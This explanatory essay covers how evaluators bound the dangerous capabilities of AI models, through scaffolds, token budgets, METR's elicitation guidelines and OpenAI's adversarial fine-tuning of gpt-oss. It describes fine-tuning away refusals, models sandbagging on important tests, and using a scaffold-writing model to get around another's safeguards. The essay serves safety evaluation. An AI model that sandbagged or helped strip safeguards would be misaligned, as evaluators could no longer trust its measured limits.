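People have designed most scaffolds so far, but models now do some of this work. ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG, a third scaffold that let it write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including search algorithms, planners and models of the game's rules. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for the guards' movements. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

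The user of such a system only has to supply a place to run code. Programs that rewrite prompts automatically, such as GEPA, also save labour. This weakens the argument that a red team of 100 contractors can stand in for a lone attacker, because the attacker may soon have the equivalent of many assistants. The developer has to count the work of these automated assistants as part of the outsiders' effort, including work done by AI systems released after the test.

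There are two reasons not to exaggerate this. First, the puzzle games make it easy for a model to improve its tools because they give quick, clear feedback, which many dangerous tasks don't. Second, someone with an AI system good enough to elicit a dangerous ability from an older model could often use the newer system for the task itself. The older model's limit matters most when the newer system has safeguards that stop it from doing the task but not from writing scaffolds.

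### Can anyone forecast the gains?

If gains from larger budgets followed a regular curve, a developer could measure a model with a few affordable budgets and extend the line. On hacking tasks they are fairly regular. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

success rate ≈ a + c × log₂(tokens).

AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so c is about 5.4 points per doubling. Extending the line to 1 billion tokens, another 4.3 doublings, would give about 53%. AISI mentions a test in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software, so a budget that large is no longer absurd. But the trend can't continue indefinitely, because no success rate can exceed 100%, and a model may stop improving long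 before that.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examined how solution quality changed with budget for four agent systems, using budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measured quality in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. The agents kept improving across the whole range, and the paper compares them with the simple alternative of making many independent attempts and keeping the best.

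That alternative gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in the budget. Suppose one player makes ten attempts and an opponent makes one, all with the same model. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first player wins 10 times out of 11, or ten times as often as the opponent. The same holds for 100 attempts against ten. At the largest budgets, every agent system in the study gained less than this. Beyond a certain point, a user who can recognise the best solution would therefore do better to start again than to continue one run.

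A forecaster can use this to predict that a single long run will probably improve more and more slowly on a logarithmic scale, and that additional independent attempts will improve results at a known rate. However, Elo points only compare solutions with each other, so a lead of 400 points doesn't show whether the better solution is good enough to do harm.

A single model's results on a single task can be far less regular than the average. *TML-Bench* (2026) gave agents 4, 10 and 20 minutes to build predictive models from tables of data. Scores improved with time on average, but in 17 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the score dropped at least once as the time increased. Each score summarises just five successful runs, so some of the drops are probably noise. A developer worried about one dangerous task would need many more runs to fit a reliable trend for it.

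A developer may also misjudge a new model by relying on the curve for an old one. AISI had used runs of 2.5 million tokens per task to estimate how fast the time horizon on hacking tasks was growing from one model to the next. With 50 million tokens, the growth over the past year was about 60% faster. A forecast based on what earlier models gained from extra tokens would therefore have been too low for later ones. AISI still lists it as an open question whether runs with few tokens can predict the results of runs with many.

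New scaffolds are harder to forecast than larger budgets because there is no quantity to extrapolate. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 54.8% to 59.3% and then 62.7% over the three highest reasoning settings. Extrapolating that series would have given a score in the mid-60s for the next step, but Astra was already scoring over 98% with the Provider Adapter.

Starace cites work by Ndzomga (2026) that compared 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. When the scaffold changed, predictions of the models' scores got worse, but the order of the models stayed fairly stable. So a developer may be able to predict which of its models will be the most capable with next year's scaffolds without knowing whether any will cross a fixed danger threshold.

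## How do evaluators turn a best effort into a usable limit?

Evaluators can make a claim limited to a group of people, their resources and a period, even though they can't rule out a better prompt in the future. For example, they might claim that no individual with $100,000 and access only to the hosted service will get this model to complete more than 70% of these tasks before next April. Without the budget, the claim would have to cover governments, and without the date, it would have to cover methods nobody has invented yet. The claim could still be wrong, but evaluators can gather evidence for it in a few weeks.

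### Are the evaluators stronger than the people they stand for?

In a post for Redwood Research, Clymer derives a limit from a best effort by comparing the evaluators' labour and skill with the attackers'. In his example, 100 contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. If the contractors work full time for four weeks, they put in 16,000 hours, far more than a lone attacker could. But 10,000 hobbyists who each spend two hours on the model put in 20,000, and if they post what works, the attacker can use it without doing the work.

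Clymer replies that the red team can read the same posts, so it stays ahead of the terrorists as long as it tests with everything the community has published. Since his comparison holds only while the deployment doesn't change, he proposes treating a real service as a series of short periods in which little changes. The developer tests the model under conditions slightly more favourable to attackers than the current ones, and tests again when scaffolds or training methods improve.

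Evaluators have some advantages that partly make up for having less time:

| | Evaluators at the developer | Users of a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | can train them away | have to get around them |
| Weights | can fine-tune them | can't, unless the developer sells fine-tuning |
| Tokens | as many as the developer will pay for | as many as they will pay for |
| People | dozens or hundreds | possibly millions |
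| Time | usually weeks | until the developer withdraws the model |
| Methods | those known at the time of the test | later ones too |

Someone who wants dangerous help from a hosted model has to find a prompt that both gets past its refusals and brings out its best work. Evaluators can instead use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request, and concentrate on the quality of the answers. They can use the same version for many different tests. Clymer expects this training to remove a general aversion to harm, provided it includes some dangerous tasks, but it might not remove sandbagging that occurs only on a few important tests. For those tests, he suggests fine-tuning the model on the specific ability.

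### Which failures would somebody else fix?

Even a large red team runs out of time and leaves some failures that another team could fix in an afternoon. In its guidelines for this problem, METR (2024) tells evaluators to estimate what a moderate amount of further work would achieve, instead of doing all of it themselves.

The evaluators divide their tasks into a development set and a test set. They improve the prompts, the scaffold and the fine-tuning on the development tasks, then run the model on test tasks they haven't used for this. They read every run that fell short of full marks and put each failure into one of three classes:

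| Class | Example | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits its answer unchecked, with plenty of tokens left | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks, but let it count on the test |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Choose either treatment |

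A failure is spurious if a small amount of training or a small change to the scaffold would fix it on almost any task. To identify these failures, METR checks whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct the mistake, and whether the model keeps making it in the same direction. Other failures are trade-offs, which are easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may hurt performance on another.

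Suppose the agent succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs, and in 15 of the others it submits an answer without checking it. Counting those 15 as successes raises the score to 55%. This may be too high, since some of the 15 would have failed anyway, but overestimating is acceptable for an upper bound. METR acknowledges that the estimate can also be too low if evaluators mistake a fixable failure for a real one or if a weakness never shows up as a specific failure.

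In the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, of METR, contrasts such a protocol with an ordinary benchmark, which is usually just a data set. Two teams with the same data set can get very different scores if only one fixes the obvious faults first.

The guidelines end with the evaluators declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough to cover what further elicitation would add. METR recommends checking both claims later, by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the forecast with what people eventually achieved. It also suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model.

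However, when METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The procedure can also fail to produce a limit. When METR had early access to OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, so many of the failures still looked fixable at the end that it couldn't confidently put an upper bound on the models' capabilities.

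### From a score to a date

An example protocol that METR (2024) released with the guidelines turns test results into a single number to which evaluators can add a margin. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 holds tasks of one to four minutes, level 1 tasks of four to sixteen, and each further level multiplies the times by four. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get L. The agent's time horizon in hours is then

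H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on all tasks at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4. Its L is 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34, so H is about 1.7 hours. Adding a margin of half a level doubles H to 3.4 hours, because 4^0.5 = 2.

METR then compares the adjusted number with a threshold. It was willing to defend only one, which it described as very conservative. METR judged that a model with a measured horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm by acting autonomously. The best models can now do hacking tasks that take people many hours, so evaluators can no longer use this threshold to clear them.

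According to *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, the margin has to cover weak elicitation by the laboratory and future advances in elicitation, and sometimes give a few months' warning before the model reaches the real threshold. The margin also has to cover chance. METR found that success could vary a lot between runs of the same agent with the same prompt, so in its protocol it tells evaluators who want to be 95% confident to repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold.

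An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A developer hosts a model and decides that it needs stronger safeguards if anyone could get it to complete 70% of a certain kind of task. On 200 test tasks, the best version that the evaluators can produce, with or without fine-tuning, scores 42%. They add 6 points for luck in which 200 tasks they happened to draw, and 4 because another team might have done slightly better. That makes 52%. They expect later methods to add one point a month, so

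limit after t months = 52 + t.

They plan to retest after six months, when the limit will be 58%, comfortably below 70%. Now suppose later methods in fact add four points a month:

| | 1 point a month | 4 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Limit today | 52% | 52% |
| After 3 months | 55% | 64% |
| After 6 months, at the retest | 58% | 76% |
| Limit reaches 70% after | 18 months | 4.5 months |

At the faster rate, the developer can no longer rule out dangerous performance during the last six weeks before the retest, even though the original measurement was sound. If a retest takes a month and new safeguards take another two weeks, the developer would have to start retesting by the end of the third month.

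Assuming a steady rate is also optimistic. The two harnesses that ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra produced scores about 36 points apart, and a jump of that size would take this model past 70% as soon as the better harness came out. The developer should therefore also retest when someone publishes a promising scaffold or when its own product gains a feature such as memory.

Evaluators have little evidence for choosing the monthly rate. METR ran its experiments on GPT-4 agents partly to inform such margins, but the gain from its own improvements may have been due to chance. METR also found that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its simplest one, so a typical user's first attempt is a poor guide to what determined users will achieve. A developer could get better evidence by retesting its older models each year with new methods. If three out of ten models exceeded their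 original limits, the current margin is probably too small.

### A release that rested on fine-tuning

OpenAI needed a limit that would hold without retesting when it considered releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, in August 2025. Developers of other open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which is poor evidence about a version an attacker has retrained. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to retrain the model as an attacker would, before an attacker could.

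The researchers imagined an adversary who had good technical skills, could collect specialised data, and could spend perhaps several million dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They played this role themselves, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further on biology questions with a web browser, and separately on hacking puzzles with a command line, keeping the hardest puzzles for the test.

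OpenAI's written rules, the Preparedness Framework, define a risk level called High, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its o3 model to be below High in both biology and hacking, so the researchers used o3 as a baseline. To see whether the release would give attackers anything new, they also compared the biology results with those of three models whose weights anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

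| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | large on several tests | small, and possibly due to chance |
| Compared with o3 | one point better on one of four main tests, worse on the others | no better on any test |
| Compared with other open models | usually the best, often by a small margin | not tested |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure its ability. The retrained version did better than the researchers' estimate for human experts. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even with training data for that skill. On four further tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

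On hacking tasks, the researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, and had the model choose among several actions at each step. Neither added more than four percentage points. They estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest puzzles to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

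The model often failed at hacking for reasons not specific to hacking, such as misjudging time limits or giving up early and guessing. METR's guidelines count giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, so a team following them would have fixed such runs or counted them as successes, and got a higher score. But the training on hacking puzzles should have discouraged giving up early, and the model apparently still did it, so this fault may be harder to fix than METR's classification implies.

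Wallace and colleagues list ways they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. They also didn't retrain the other open models or give them the same tools, which makes those models look weaker than they are and exaggerates what gpt-oss would add.

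OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI then released the weights.

### What did the outside reviewers object to?

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. Some of the recommendations improved the study by leading OpenAI to correct a version of the laboratory-procedures test that had overestimated performance and to add training data for that skill. The test mattered because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline.

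METR's main remaining complaint is that OpenAI has not published the scores that would make a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. Without the thresholds, an outsider can check that the retrained model mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High. If o3 was only just below High, a modest improvement in scaffolds would overturn the result.

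The review was narrow. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though it says its conclusions didn't change. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the imagined adversary. METR gives the example of a biology company that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights and save most of the cost.

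The study therefore supports a claim about an adversary with a few million dollars and mid-2025 methods. It supports that claim much more strongly than a test of refusals would have, because the researchers had better training software than most attackers would.

### Why can't a developer retest released weights and withdraw them?

A developer can still retest a model after releasing its weights, but it can't do much about the result. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it can neither add safeguards to downloaded copies nor revoke access to them. If a hosted model gets a bad result, the developer can add filters, lower the token limit, restrict who may use the model, or switch it off. Clymer's method of retesting therefore depends on the developer keeping the weights secure. If someone steals them, the developer is in the same position as if it had released them.

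In the invented example, the margin for a hosted model has to last only until the next retest, while the margin for released weights has to last for as long as anyone might want to misuse the model. If the limit rises by one percentage point a month, it goes from 52% to 70% in a year and a half, and people keep using downloaded models for longer than that. To release the weights, the developer would need either a much lower starting score or a reason to think the model will soon stop mattering.

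Wallace and colleagues give a reason of the second kind: attackers could already download other models that were nearly as capable. Later methods affect this argument less, because a new scaffold will often help those models too. But if every developer reasons this way, small steps can add up to a dangerous model without any single release looking important. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say developers should also consider the absolute risk.

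### What do the written rules ask for?

Several sets of rules now include some version of Clymer's comparison. Signatories to the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to test with tools and scaffolds like those that real users will have. They also agree to include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment.

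Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best available scaffolds, and for fine-tuning it if OpenAI will release the weights. The framework treats each round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may eventually get from the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, called for testing a model without safety training, using the resources of a realistic attacker. It supplemented these tests with an informal forecast of how much elicitation would improve before the next full round.

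The three texts agree on the evaluators' advantages but don't say how many points of margin are enough. The Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, also leaves the final decision to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some judgement is unavoidable, since no test covers everything an attacker might try. But if the developer doesn't publish the threshold, the margin and the retest date before the test, outsiders can't tell whether it changed any of them after seeing the score.

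### Limits without a model or a date

Readers often find claims about what AI can't do in academic papers, but these papers seldom specify the conditions such a claim needs. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They first posted the audit in May 2026 and revised it in September.

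They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available when the paper's researchers ran their tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 on this index, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about four points with each year of publication.

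The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on assumed test dates. Most papers don't state when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The models were behind under every assumption, but 3.52 is a safer estimate for papers that give a date than 10.45 is for the literature as a whole.

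The missing details matter more for an upper bound than the age of the models does. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract this information, and could get the full text of only about a quarter of the papers:

| What the reader would need to know | Share of papers that give it |
|---|---|
| Date of the tests (full text) | 18.4% |
| Whether a reasoning model had its reasoning mode on (full text) | 21.2% |
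| Whether a model that can use tools had any (full text) | 5.6% |

They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the model tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at some diagnosis may take this as a limit on every current system, even though the researchers tested a small model without tools two years earlier.

The audit doesn't show that any of these conclusions is false, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests with newer models or better elicitation. They also found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind than papers with positive ones did. The core of their proposed reporting checklist fits in about two sentences: the exact model, the kind of capability claim, and whether reasoning was on. Anyone using a failed test as an upper bound would also need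 the date, the tools, the token budget and some account of how hard the researchers tried to make the model succeed.
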